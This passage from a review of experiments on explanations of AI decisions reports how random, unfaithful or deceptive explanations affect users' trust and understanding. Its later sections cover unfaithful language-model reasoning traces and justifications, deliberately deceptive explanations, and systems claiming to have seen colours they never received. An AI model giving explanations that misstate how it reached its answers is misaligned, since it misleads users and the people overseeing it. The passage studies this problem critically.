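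In five conditions, the analysts also saw six features that supposedly explained the score, coloured green if they lowered it and red if they raised it. Three of these conditions used real explanations from standard methods, including SHAP. A fourth used features drawn at random from the full set. The fifth used features that no analyst would take seriously, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of the internet address. Each condition covered 500 purchases, or about 170 per analyst.

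None of the explanations improved the analysts' decisions. The main measure, the share of possible revenue lost through mistakes, was 8.9% with the score alone, 9.0% with random explanations, 9.7% with irrelevant ones and between 9.7% and 11.6% with real ones. The differences from the score alone were not significant.

After each decision, the analysts rated their confidence in it and the quality of the information they had. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and of 27% to 36% with real explanations. With random or irrelevant explanations, confidence fell back to about the level of the score alone. Ratings of the information fell much further, to below those the analysts gave when they had no score or explanation, although they still had all the same data.

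Random reasons made the information seem worse than no reasons did, which is the clearest support here for the confusion prediction and contradicts the placebo prediction. The result also fits the expectation that a loan officer who reads many letters will notice what a single applicant misses. The analysts knew what fraud looks like, and they saw enough explanations to notice that some made no sense.

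The order of the conditions weakens this evidence. The analysts worked through the real explanations first and the random and irrelevant ones last, so they could compare the bad explanations with good ones they had just used. They may also have been tired of the experiment by then. Only three analysts took part, which is very few however many purchases each reviewed, and their ratings were about the decision and the information, not their understanding of the model.

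The analysts passed fewer cases to a senior colleague when they saw random explanations (1.2%) or irrelevant ones (1.6%) than when they saw the score alone (2.2%). If they had felt less able to decide, they would probably have passed on more. Amarasinghe and colleagues think the analysts had become better at ignoring explanations. A company that monitored only decisions and speed would not have discovered that the explanations were random, but asking the analysts would have revealed a problem.

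Simulating readers with language models is cheaper than testing fraud analysts, but it could miss the reaction that a test with random explanations is meant to detect. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had two language models act as non-expert readers and make 2,730 judgments about forecasts of a household's electricity use. Written explanations raised the models' stated confidence without making them more accurate, and a placebic control indicated that the presence of text caused this, regardless of what it said. The fraud analysts' confidence did depend on what the explanations said.

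## When users notice an empty or wrong explanation

Random explanations put off the fraud analysts but made people judging hotel reviews follow a model more often. Such explanations can confuse users only if the users notice that something is wrong.

### Random highlights on tweets

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, compared random highlights with real ones and with none, and asked people how well they understood the system. Few experiments come closer to directly testing whether random explanations confuse users. Participants imagined running the social media pages of a company with teenage customers. They labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled the same tweets again while seeing a classifier's verdict. The classifier was right about 97%, 76% or 3% of the time.

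Some participants saw only the verdict. Others also saw four coloured words in each tweet, either words that had led to the verdict or words that a program picked at random. The 286 people who gave usable answers made up nine groups of about 32. They rated three statements about their understanding on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Classifier's accuracy | No highlights | Random highlights | Real highlights |
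|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| 76% | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 3% | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With all three classifiers, people who saw random highlights rated their understanding lower than people who saw none. The difference for the 76% accurate classifier is more than three times its standard error and almost certainly real. The difference is borderline for the 97% accurate classifier and could be due to chance for the 3% accurate one. These results support the confusion prediction and contradict the placebo prediction, since even the real highlights didn't clearly raise perceived understanding.

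Random highlights scored 0.9 points below real ones with the 76% classifier, but only 0.2 points below with the 97% classifier. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that seeing three or four wrong verdicts in 15 tweets may have made people using the 76% classifier more alert to how the system worked. Nonsensical highlights would then have given them a second reason to doubt it. But the difference between the two gaps is only about twice its standard error, so it needs to be tested in a larger study.

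The random highlights carried some information. Four words are more than a quarter of an average tweet, and a random four will sometimes include the insult. When the researchers gave the 97% classifier only the four random words, it produced its original classification 74% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. *Trust in automated decision making* (Papenmeier, 2019), the master's thesis on the same experiment, calls these highlights "placebic", although they are random rather than empty.

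The bottom row of the table is a reason to be cautious about ratings of perceived understanding. The researchers built the 3% classifier by training the 97% one on reversed labels, so anyone who reversed its verdicts could predict it just as well. Yet without highlights, people rated their understanding at 2.9 for the 3% classifier and 4.1 for the 97% one. They seem to have felt they understood a system when it agreed with them. A low rating after a random explanation may therefore partly reflect disapproval of the system.

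Participants' behaviour was harder to interpret than what they said. With the 76% classifier, participants sometimes began with the same wrong label as the system. They corrected it in 19% of these cases when they saw random highlights, 9% with real highlights and 5% with none. This suggests that random highlights made them more critical and helped them correct mistakes. However, Papenmeier and colleagues warn that their behavioural measure gave ambiguous results and varied a lot between people.

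### Cats, dogs and patches of grass

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that an odd explanation can also change how often people think a system is right. They showed 60 students 40 photographs of cats and dogs, each with a label that supposedly came from a classifier. For half of the students 95% of the labels were right, and for the other half 70%. Each half was split into three groups of about ten. One group saw only the labels, another also saw red boxes around distinctive features such as eyes, ears and snouts, and the third saw the labels with boxes around the background or plain patches of fur.

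All the students could see whether a photograph showed a cat, so those at a given accuracy level had the same evidence about the classifier. They then guessed whether the classifier would be right about each of 50 new photographs. Students who had seen the background boxes expected significantly more errors than either of the other groups. The type of explanation accounted for about 29% of the variation in how far these expectations were from the classifier's true accuracy.

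The students also estimated the accuracy directly, as a percentage. The background boxes lowered this estimate too, but only the difference from the group without boxes was significant. Sensible boxes did not raise either measure above that group's level. This matches the results for the tweets, where bad explanations also hurt and good ones did not help.

Nourani and colleagues made the mismatch easy to notice. They drew the boxes by hand, since a random box would sometimes land on a face, then tested them on 14 people and dropped or revised any that did not look clearly good or clearly bad. The students also had to rate how well each box explained the label, so they could hardly ignore it. Other users may look less closely, as people in Chu and colleagues' age-guessing study seem to have done. The cat and dog experiment shows how people respond once they have looked at a strange explanation,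 but gives little evidence of how often they look. It also measured beliefs about accuracy, not whether people felt they understood.

### Reasons for a coin toss

*Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite effect with explanations unrelated to the system's reasoning. Its 162 participants predicted whether a person had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day at a given place in Australia, or whether water was safe to drink. Each person did two of these tasks, with four cases in each. After making a prediction, they saw the prediction of a system called SAL3 and could keep or change their own.

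SAL3 guessed at random. The researchers chose cases in which half of its guesses were right and avoided any with an obvious answer. One group saw only the guess, while the other also saw a reason, which a separate program produced by searching the data for similar cases. For example, it might report that 86.36% of people with similar values for age, glucose level and other features also had a low risk of stroke. If too few similar cases supported the guess, the program instead listed features that, if different, would supposedly have changed it. The figures came from real data, but they were misleading as explanations because SAL3 had not used any of the features.

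When SAL3's answer differed from a participant's first answer, the odds that the participant switched were 2.2 times as high with a reason as without one, though the 95% confidence interval is wide (1.04 to 4.56). Participants who got reasons were also more confident in their final answers and more likely to agree that they trusted the system. Sadeghi and colleagues did not ask participants how well they thought they understood the system.

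### Sorting the studies

Sadeghi and colleagues try to explain why experiments on explanations and trust have conflicting results. They sort the experiments by whether users can easily judge the system's answer and whether the explanation is faithful, which they call "genuine".

| | Answer easy to judge | Answer hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine explanation | Little effect on trust, or less trust if the explanation exposes a flaw | More trust |
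| Misleading explanation | Little effect, though a persuasive reason may soften the reaction to an error | More trust, even if the system is wrong |

The reasoning is that people who can see whether an answer is right don't need the explanation and may skip it, while people who can't will look for other signs of quality, such as whether the answer comes with a reason. Their experiment covers only the bottom right cell, so the rest of the grid depends on comparisons with other studies. The table below applies the grid to experiments that compared an unfaithful explanation with none.

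| Experiment | Answer easy to judge? | Effect of the unfaithful explanation | Does the grid fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nourani and colleagues, cats and dogs | Yes | Lower estimates of accuracy | No |
| Papenmeier and colleagues, tweets, 76% classifier | Mostly | Less trust and perceived understanding | No |
| Chu and colleagues, ages | Partly | No significant change in agreement | Yes |
| Lai and Tan, hotel reviews | No | More agreement | Yes |
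| Sadeghi and colleagues, stroke, rain and water | No | More trust and agreement | Yes |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues, card fraud | Not at once | Lower ratings of the information | No |

The grid's predictions are poor in the easy column, where two of the three experiments found that an unfaithful explanation lowered people's opinion of the system. They also fail for the fraud analysts. Sadeghi and colleagues allow for exceptions. For instance, they suggest that users may give up on explanations when a task is too uncertain. Such exceptions make the grid harder to refute but less useful for predicting what a new group of users will do.

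A likely weakness of the grid is that it sorts explanations by whether they are genuine, when users can only see whether they are plausible. SAL3's reasons and the highlights on patches of grass were equally unfaithful, but only the highlights looked absurd. Sorting by plausibility instead fits most of the studies. Implausible explanations lowered opinions of the system in the studies of cats and dogs, tweets and card fraud, and plausible ones raised trust or agreement in those of stroke risk and hotel reviews. The age-guessing study is the main exception, since implausible maps had little effect there. This sorting is tentative, because it was done after the results were known and the experiments measured different outcomes.

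The Eurovision experiment by Spillner and colleagues falls somewhere in between. Participants heard 20 seconds of each of ten old contest entries, read the lyrics, and guessed whether the song had come first or last. They guessed correctly about two-thirds of the time. They then saw the predictions of a fictitious AI system that was right half the time. Half of the participants also got the explanations built around a random line of the lyrics.

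People who got these explanations seemed to follow the system less but trust it more. Seven of 40 changed at least one answer to match the system, compared with 10 of 40 without explanations. The median trust score was −0.22 with explanations and −0.55 without, on a scale from −2 to 2. Both differences may be due to chance. A difference of three people could easily be chance, and only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire. On average, both groups switched in 8% of the cases where the system disagreed with them.

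Of the 23 people who commented on how plausible the explanations were, only two called them implausible. One noticed contradictions between reasons that sounded fine individually. The researchers had told everyone that the system was given only the artist, country and lyrics, yet some explanations praised the singer's delivery or the tempo. No one pointed this out, and two people wrongly concluded that the system took the melody or the instruments into account.

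### What makes people notice

The best-supported finding is that users notice a bad explanation when they can see at a glance that it clashes with common sense. Nourani and colleagues randomly assigned students to see sensible or senseless boxes and kept everything else the same, so the boxes must have caused the lower expectations. The evidence is still thin, because the study had only about 20 students per type of explanation and a single task. The Eurovision comments suggest that the clash has to be obvious, since people did not keep in mind what the system was supposed to know and compare it with each new text.

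*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a hiring experiment. In it, 218 people judged six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. They read each applicant's CV and saw a suitability score, supposedly from an algorithm. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as work experience and final grade, had affected the score. When the score was too low, so were the bars. In one chart, an applicant's final grade was a strong disadvantage, although the CV on the same page showed that it was above average.

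People with charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people without them, and did not find those scores any more surprising. Hunsicker and colleagues had expected the charts to help people catch the wrong scores. People with charts also rated their understanding of the algorithm higher, at 3.04 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.58 without charts. The contradiction was on the page, but people had to check each bar against the CV to find it. A letter from a bank would usually require the same kind of checking.

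Prior expectations clearly affected how people reacted to the scores themselves. Participants rated how far each score was from what they had expected, and wrong scores were 0.62 points more surprising than accurate ones. Each extra point of surprise went with 0.72 points less trust. The product of these two figures, 0.45, is about the same as the total difference in trust between accurate and wrong scores (0.44), so surprise can statistically account for the whole loss of trust.

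This does not prove that surprise caused the loss. People rated both surprise and trust right after seeing each score, so the two answers may express one overall impression. Hunsicker and colleagues also made surprise the central link only after registering a different analysis. There is fairly good evidence that expectations about a system's answers matter, but much weaker evidence for expectations about its explanations. Most end users probably have firmer expectations about whether they deserve a loan than about which factors a bank's model should use.

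It is less clear how much being able to check the answer helps. Users who can check it can catch the system's mistakes, which may make them suspicious of its reasons too, as the results for the 76% tweet classifier suggest. But they also have less reason to read an explanation. Sadeghi and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people more often said they had mostly ignored the AI on an easy task than on a hard one.

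None of these experiments varied how easy the answer was to check while keeping the explanations the same. The SAL3 experiment came closest, by comparing participants with different levels of confidence. If uncertainty makes people rely on reasons, the reasons should have swayed the least confident participants most. Those participants switched far more often overall, but the effect of the reasons did not depend significantly on confidence. The effect even seemed largest among fairly confident people, whose rate of switching rose from under 25% to over 50%. How easily people can check an answer plausibly matters, but the evidence for this is indirect.

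Results on expertise conflict. The fraud analysts evidently recognised bad reasons, but there were only three of them and they had just seen better ones. In the hiring experiment, 88 of the 218 participants had some experience of selecting applicants, and this made no significant difference to the results. But such experience is weak evidence of expertise, and it does not involve checking an algorithm's reasons. By contrast, a bird identification study by Morrison and colleagues (2024) found that incorrect explanations could deceive people with no knowledge of the subject. Knowing the subject probably helps people who see many explanations and have to judge each one, but nobody has tested this with a reasonable number of experts.

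There is almost no evidence on whether higher stakes make people more likely to notice an empty or wrong explanation. In the copier experiment, the empty reason stopped working when the favour was large, but it came from a stranger making a request, not from an AI system explaining itself. None of the experiments in this section compared low stakes with high ones. Some involved stroke risk or hiring, but no participant stood to lose their health or a job. Someone refused a real loan may read the letter far more carefully than a volunteer would, but may also be upset, in a hurry, or resigned to the decision. We therefore can't assume that high stakes make people notice.

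### When noticing penalises a faithful explanation

Users who distrust strange reasons have some protection against random explanations, but they will also distrust a faithful explanation if the model works in an unfamiliar way. Nourani and colleagues point out that a real classifier could well use a patch of grass or fur to tell cats from dogs. Boxes around the grass would then be accurate, but people would still think less of the system because of them.

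Something like this may have happened with the tweets. People trusted the 97%-accurate classifier significantly less when they saw the words it really used than when they saw only its labels. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that its statistical cues did not match the cues a person would use to recognise an insult.

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 letters explaining a model's decisions, of which 10 are random and 90 are faithful. She rejects every letter that cites a factor she finds odd. That leads her to reject 60% of the random letters (6) and, because the model partly relies on patterns she doesn't know, 30% of the faithful ones (27). The other 4 random letters get through. These numbers are invented, but they show that when most explanations are faithful, most of the rejected ones can be too. If a bank rewrote its letters until nobody complained, it would end up with reasons that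 sounded plausible but might not be true.

Users are sometimes right to trust a model less after seeing a strange explanation. Sadeghi and colleagues recall a well-known demonstration in which people lost trust in an image classifier after an explanation showed that it recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Such a classifier will fail on a wolf in a forest. The students in the cat and dog experiment may have reasoned in the same way. A classifier that looks at grass might get 38 of 40 photographs right and still do worse on new ones, so the students were not necessarily wrong to expect more errors. Users cannot tell from a strange explanation whether it misdescribes the model, reveals a bad shortcut, or reveals a reliable pattern that people have overlooked. To find out, they would have to check the explanation against the model and test the model on new kinds of cases, and end users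 can rarely do either.

### What people learn when they do not notice

Wrong explanations can also affect what people know about the subject. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. After a short test, they classified 12 buildings with one of four kinds of help, then six more without any. A language model provided the advice and the explanations. The advice was always right, but the incorrect explanations described features of the wrong style that seemed to match the picture.

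The mistake was hard for the user to notice. The advice gave her no reason to be suspicious, she knew little about architecture, and she could not have found the mistake by looking at the building. She could check the explanation by opening a short description of each style, but she had to decide to do so.

| Help with the 12 buildings (40 people each) | Correct with help | Correct afterwards | Score for describing the styles |
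|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and incorrect explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

While they had help, people given incorrect explanations did significantly worse than people given correct ones, even though both groups could have scored 100% by following the advice. Some must have rejected a right answer, perhaps because they found the explanation unconvincing and concluded that the advice was wrong.

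Spitzer and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that incorrect explanations impair people's ability to do the task alone afterwards. The 9-point difference from correct explanations in the final test was not significant (p = 0.085), and people with incorrect explanations scored about the same as people who had received only advice. People with incorrect explanations also improved on their first test score by 11 points, compared with 14 points for the other two groups that had help.

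There is slightly better evidence on what people believed about the styles. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model graded the answers for correctness. People who had read incorrect explanations scored significantly lower than people who had received the same advice without explanations (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons), but not significantly lower than the other two groups. Some of them may have learned wrong rules, although vague descriptions could also have received low scores.

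On average, they trusted the AI nearly as much as people who got correct explanations (47% and 49% of the maximum), and slightly more than people who got the advice without explanations (45%). The study took about 15 minutes, so it doesn't show whether they would still have believed the wrong rules a week later.

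## Results with explanations written by language models

A bank could use a language model to write its refusal letters. Given the application and the decision, the model would produce a smooth paragraph on why someone with this income and these debts is a poor risk. The reasons would almost always fit the decision and the applicant's case, because the model was given both. But they might not describe how the bank's system reached its decision, and if the model had no access to that system, they would only be guesses about it.

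Users in earlier experiments objected to highlights that clashed with common sense, such as boxes around a patch of grass. Explanations written by language models seldom clash with it so obviously, so readers see fewer signs of a problem even when the text has nothing to do with how the system works.

### Traces, summaries and justifications

Language models now also give many of the answers, and users can see different kinds of text next to an answer. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. A summary is a shorter version of that trace, often written by a separate model. A justification comes after the answer, when the same model or another one is asked to explain why the answer is right.

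| Text | When the model writes it | How it could misdescribe where the answer came from |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Before the answer | The model may rely on something it did not write down, or write steps that made no difference |
| Summary | After the trace | It repeats the trace's faults and may leave out false starts |
| Justification | After the answer | It argues for the answer, whatever produced it |

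Users often can't tell whether they are reading a model's reasoning trace or a justification written afterwards. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not show the raw traces, only what seem to be summaries. Some of what users see may be such justifications.

### How faithful the text is

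Many tests of faithfulness are designed to expose unfaithful explanations. For example, a researcher might plant a misleading cue in the question, check that it changes the answer, and see whether the explanation mentions it. Palod and colleagues cite 2025 papers by Chen and colleagues and by Arcuschin and colleagues as evidence that models do not always follow their own traces. They also cite experiments in which the correctness of a trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the answer.

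Tests like these show that unfaithful explanations exist, but not how much a typical explanation reveals. They also become less useful as models improve and stop falling for the cues. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measured whether explanations help to predict a model's behaviour, using a version of forward simulation with language models in place of users:

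1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same data set that differs in one or two features, such as the patient's age.
3. A second model sees the first answer and predicts what the first model will say about the similar case, once with the explanation and once without it.
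4. The first model answers the similar case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. A perfect explanation would score 100%, a useless one 0%, and a harmful one less than 0%.

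Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Five models, including some of the 18, made the predictions. Explanations from every model made the predictions more accurate, by 4 to 11 percentage points, which gave scores from 11% to 37%. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of the explanations meant for users. A random explanation should score about zero, so these explanations were not random.

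A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Another model can write a sensible argument from the question and answer alone, but the explanation from the model that gave the answer evidently also contains information about that model's behaviour. The bank should therefore not expect a language model to explain a separate credit-scoring system's decisions as well as it explains its own.

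Still, even the best explanations corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the similar case wrong after reading them. The rate was about 15% for the smallest model and roughly 6% to 9% for the larger ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

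A reader would have seen nothing wrong with GPT-5.2's first explanation. The problem appeared only in the second case, which someone who gets a single letter from a bank never sees.

Mayne and colleagues think these failures occur mostly because the models have trouble putting into words how they use the most relevant facts. Hiding prejudice does not seem to be the main cause. When models predicted someone's income, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common if the two cases differed in education as if they did not. Differences in sex, race or age had no such effect.

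The main limitation in applying these results to end users is that the predictors were language models. People may learn less from the explanations, because language models read every word and may interpret them more easily if they share habits with the model being predicted. The test also measures whether an explanation helps predict the model's behaviour, which is slightly different from whether it describes the process behind that behaviour. A justification made up after the fact could pass if it were a good rule of thumb for what the model does.

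### Exam problems with half the answers wrong

Palod and colleagues compared how traces, summaries and justifications affect people. They recruited high school graduates online and gave each of them eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants knew enough to follow an argument but usually not enough to solve the problems. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, had answered four of each person's problems correctly and four incorrectly.

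Five groups of 25 people saw R1's answers. The first group saw only the answers. The second also saw R1's full trace, and the third a summary of the trace by another model, GPT-4o-mini. The fourth saw a justification by DeepSeek V3, which was given the problem and R1's answer and told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was not. The fifth saw arguments for and against the answer.

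For each problem, people judged whether the answer was right and earned a $0.25 bonus if their judgment was correct. They then answered a yes-or-no question about whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Said it helped them understand | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 60.4% | 54.2% |
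| Justification | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People most often felt that they understood how R1 reached its answer when they read a justification by a different model that had not seen R1's trace, and least often when they read the trace itself. The gap of 26.5 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if each person's eight ratings counted as only one, the gap would be about twice its standard error.

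However, the ratings do not show that people prefer false accounts. The justifications were limited to 250 words and argued directly for the answer. The traces were much longer, with repeated checks and changes of direction, and much of the mathematics was in plain typed symbols, so people may have rated them low because they were hard to read rather than unconvincing. People may also have taken the question to mean "Do you see how one could get this answer?" A good justification shows this even if R1 reached the answer in another way. A trace may also be unfaithful, so giving it a low rating may not be a mistake.

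V3 wrote each justification for the problem and answer on the screen, so the justifications were not random either. To test whether their content mattered, the study would have needed a group that read justifications written for other problems. The people who saw only the answer were also not asked how well they understood R1, so it's unclear how much any of the texts added to people's sense of understanding.

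### Did the explanations create false trust?

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a trace or a justification accepted about 14 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer. People accepted wrong answers about equally often in all three conditions: 54% of the time with the answer alone, 54% with a trace and 58% with a justification. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that traces and justifications persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right.

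Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the study leaves open whether justifications make people more likely to accept wrong answers. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of a justification runs from 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers accepted to 18 points more, and it would be wider if it accounted for each person judging four wrong answers.

The traces may even have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw only the answer accepted right answers 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. With a trace, the difference was 21 points, the same as with arguments for and against. But the 15-point improvement has a standard error of about 10, so it could be due to chance.

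Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the percentage of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw only the answer. The rate was 43.9% with justifications, 43.6% with summaries, 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with arguments for and against. Yet the paper's introduction says that traces and justifications significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. In a footnote, the researchers attribute the high rate without explanations to people's limited knowledge of the subjects.

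The published significance tests compare every group with the one that saw arguments for and against, so none tests whether a trace or a justification has a different effect from no explanation. In one test, people accepted significantly more wrong answers with a justification than with arguments for and against (p = 0.017), but a simple comparison of the same percentages gives p ≈ 0.12. The confidence intervals also look too narrow. For example, one odds ratio for accuracy is 0.72, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.97. With 192 yes-or-no answers in each of the two groups, the interval should extend at least from 0.48 to 1.07, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

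### What people did with text they found unhelpful

People who said that a trace had not helped them were much more sceptical of the answer. The published percentages can be turned back into counts for the 200 answers with traces:

| Rating of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

When people found a trace unhelpful, they rejected 56 answers, 38 of which were wrong. With unhelpful summaries they rejected 54, but only 31 were wrong. Finding the text unhelpful did not help people judge the answer with the other two kinds of text. People who found a justification unhelpful judged the answer correctly half the time, no better than chance.

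A feeling of not having understood can therefore be a useful warning, but it was a weak one here. People rated the trace as helpful for 62 of the 100 right answers and 51 of the 100 wrong ones. The ratings depended much more on whether the person accepted the answer than on whether it was right. However, people rated the trace after judging the answer, and someone who has just rejected an answer may be reluctant to credit the reasoning behind it, so the rejection may have caused the low rating.

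### Reasons that are false or do not follow

An AI system's false verdict can persuade people more when it comes with false reasons. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on news headlines, with 589 people and 20 observations from each. Some people saw an AI system wrongly classify a headline as true or false. Others also got a deceptive explanation from a language model. The explanations significantly increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones, compared with the wrong classification alone. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones.

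Deceptive explanations misled people less when they were logically invalid, that is, when the conclusion did not follow from the reasons. An invented example is "The report names a real hospital, so its claim about the new drug must be true." A reader can spot this flaw without knowing anything about the drug. False facts in a valid argument are harder to catch because the reader would have to look them up. This fits the earlier finding that people notice problems they can see at a glance.

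These explanations made false claims about the news, not about the model, and the experiment measured belief. A user can't easily apply the same defence to claims about how an AI system works. "We refused the loan because your income is low, and low income makes repayment less likely" is a valid argument even if the system based its decision on the applicant's postcode.

Palod and colleagues describe an experiment by Sharma and colleagues (2024) that comes closer to this problem. When people saw each language model answer and its explanation in isolation, as most users do, they rated answers with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as answers with genuine ones. The experiment measured trust, though, and people might rate their understanding differently.

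### Colours the system never saw

*The Illusion of Competence* tested whether explanations help people find out what a system cannot do. The researchers used small systems that answer questions about pictures and explain their answers in a sentence. They sometimes fed the systems a greyscale version of a picture, while participants always saw it in colour and did not know about the change. When asked to name the season in one photograph, a system answered "fall" and explained that the trees were green and the grass was dry, although its input contained no green.

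Half of the 160 participants saw only the answers, and the other half also saw the explanations. After each picture, they rated the system's abilities on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers chose pictures that the systems got right in colour and wrong in greyscale. The table gives the average ratings for the greyscale pictures, with the systems and data sets weighted equally.

| Ability | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
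|---|---|---|
| Recognises colours | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Recognises shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Recognises materials | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Understands the scene | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Is competent overall | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The explanations raised every rating, including the one for recognising colours. The researchers had expected that rating to fall or stay the same, because the explanations should have exposed the fault. But when a system named a colour, people had a reason to think it had seen that colour. The systems could often guess a plausible colour from the question or the rest of the picture, such as green for trees, so the text did not always conflict with what people saw.

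Ratings rose from 1.7 to 2.0 on a five-point scale, and "illusion of competence" is a strong name for a rise that small. People still thought poorly of the systems, as they should have after seeing wrong answers. Some of the higher ratings may also have been justified. A system that mentions "two metal spheres and a metal cube" may well recognise shapes and materials, which a bare "yes" would not have revealed. The rise for colours is the clearest mistake, because the systems had no colour information.

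The systems were much simpler than current chatbots, and the ratings covered what the systems could do, not how they reached their answers. But the systems had learned to write explanations from human examples, so their explanations could sound as if they came from someone looking at a colour picture, even when the systems had no colour information.

### Prose written from attribution scores

A language model can also turn a feature attribution into prose. This gives the model real information about the system, so the bank would probably prefer it to inventing reasons from the application form. Lukassen and colleagues did this in a study of weekly forecasts of a household's electricity use. Two language models wrote explanations of up to 200 words each from the SHAP values for each forecast, and the same two models also acted as the readers.

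In one of the five experiments, the readers estimated how far off each forecast was. All of them had the data, the SHAP values and the model's overall error figures. Some also got the explanation of that forecast, and others got the explanation of a forecast for a different week, chosen at random. Lukassen and colleagues call the mismatched text "placebic", but it contains specific claims about another week's forecast, so it is closer to a random explanation.

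| Text added to the figures | Correct estimates | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Explanation for the right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Explanation for another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The readers did about equally well in all three conditions. Confidence was slightly higher with either explanation than without one, and the two explanations did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence for Lukassen and colleagues' conclusion that text raises confidence regardless of its content. The increase with the mismatched text narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), and in another experiment with the same task, adding the right explanation to the same figures did not raise confidence significantly. The study also didn't test confidence for equivalence, so the content may still have had a small effect.

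A different experiment found a larger effect. The researchers made the forecasts unreliable by replacing the household's past electricity use with false figures, too low for the cold months and too high for the warm ones. Readers had to identify the unreliable forecasts, and they caught 30% of them without an explanation but only 15% with one. The explanations correctly reported which figures had driven the forecast but presented the false figures as normal, which can make a bad forecast look sound.

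The readers were language models, so these results don't show how people would react. Fluent text might reassure people more easily than it reassures models, as Lukassen and colleagues suspect, or people might notice that an explanation describes the wrong week. The models already had the numbers that the prose described, which makes it less surprising that the right explanations didn't help them. A person who can't read SHAP values has more to gain from an explanation in prose.

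### AI reasons in the judging of proposals

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on people. In this field experiment, judges decided which of 48 real entries to a global health competition should go through to the next round. The competition was run by MIT Solve, an initiative that funds social projects. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the 228 judges were 72 experts and 156 members of the wider community. One group worked without AI, another saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

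Across 3,002 decisions, judges with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation, especially when the AI recommended rejecting an entry. Adding rationales to the recommendations increased compliance further but did not improve decisions. Judges were more likely to comply when the rationale was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. Lane and colleagues suggest that judges used the coherence of the text as a shortcut for evaluating the entry.

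Versions of the paper differ on whether recommendations with rationales were better than no AI at all. In the 2025 conference version, both groups with AI help did better than people working alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version in which only the recommendations without rationales improved decisions. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) summarises the later result the same way, and suggests that organisations screening ideas may do best to leave the rationales out. The bank should therefore not rely on the claim that rationales cancel the benefit of the recommendation. In both versions, however, rationales increased compliance but did not improve decisions more than recommendations alone did.

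The later version attributes the result to rationales discouraging judges from overruling the AI when it was wrong. Wright reports that judges with rationales rejected many more entries that an independent expert panel would have let through. The panel is a reasonable standard, but its judgments are opinions, and an entry it liked might still have failed in practice.

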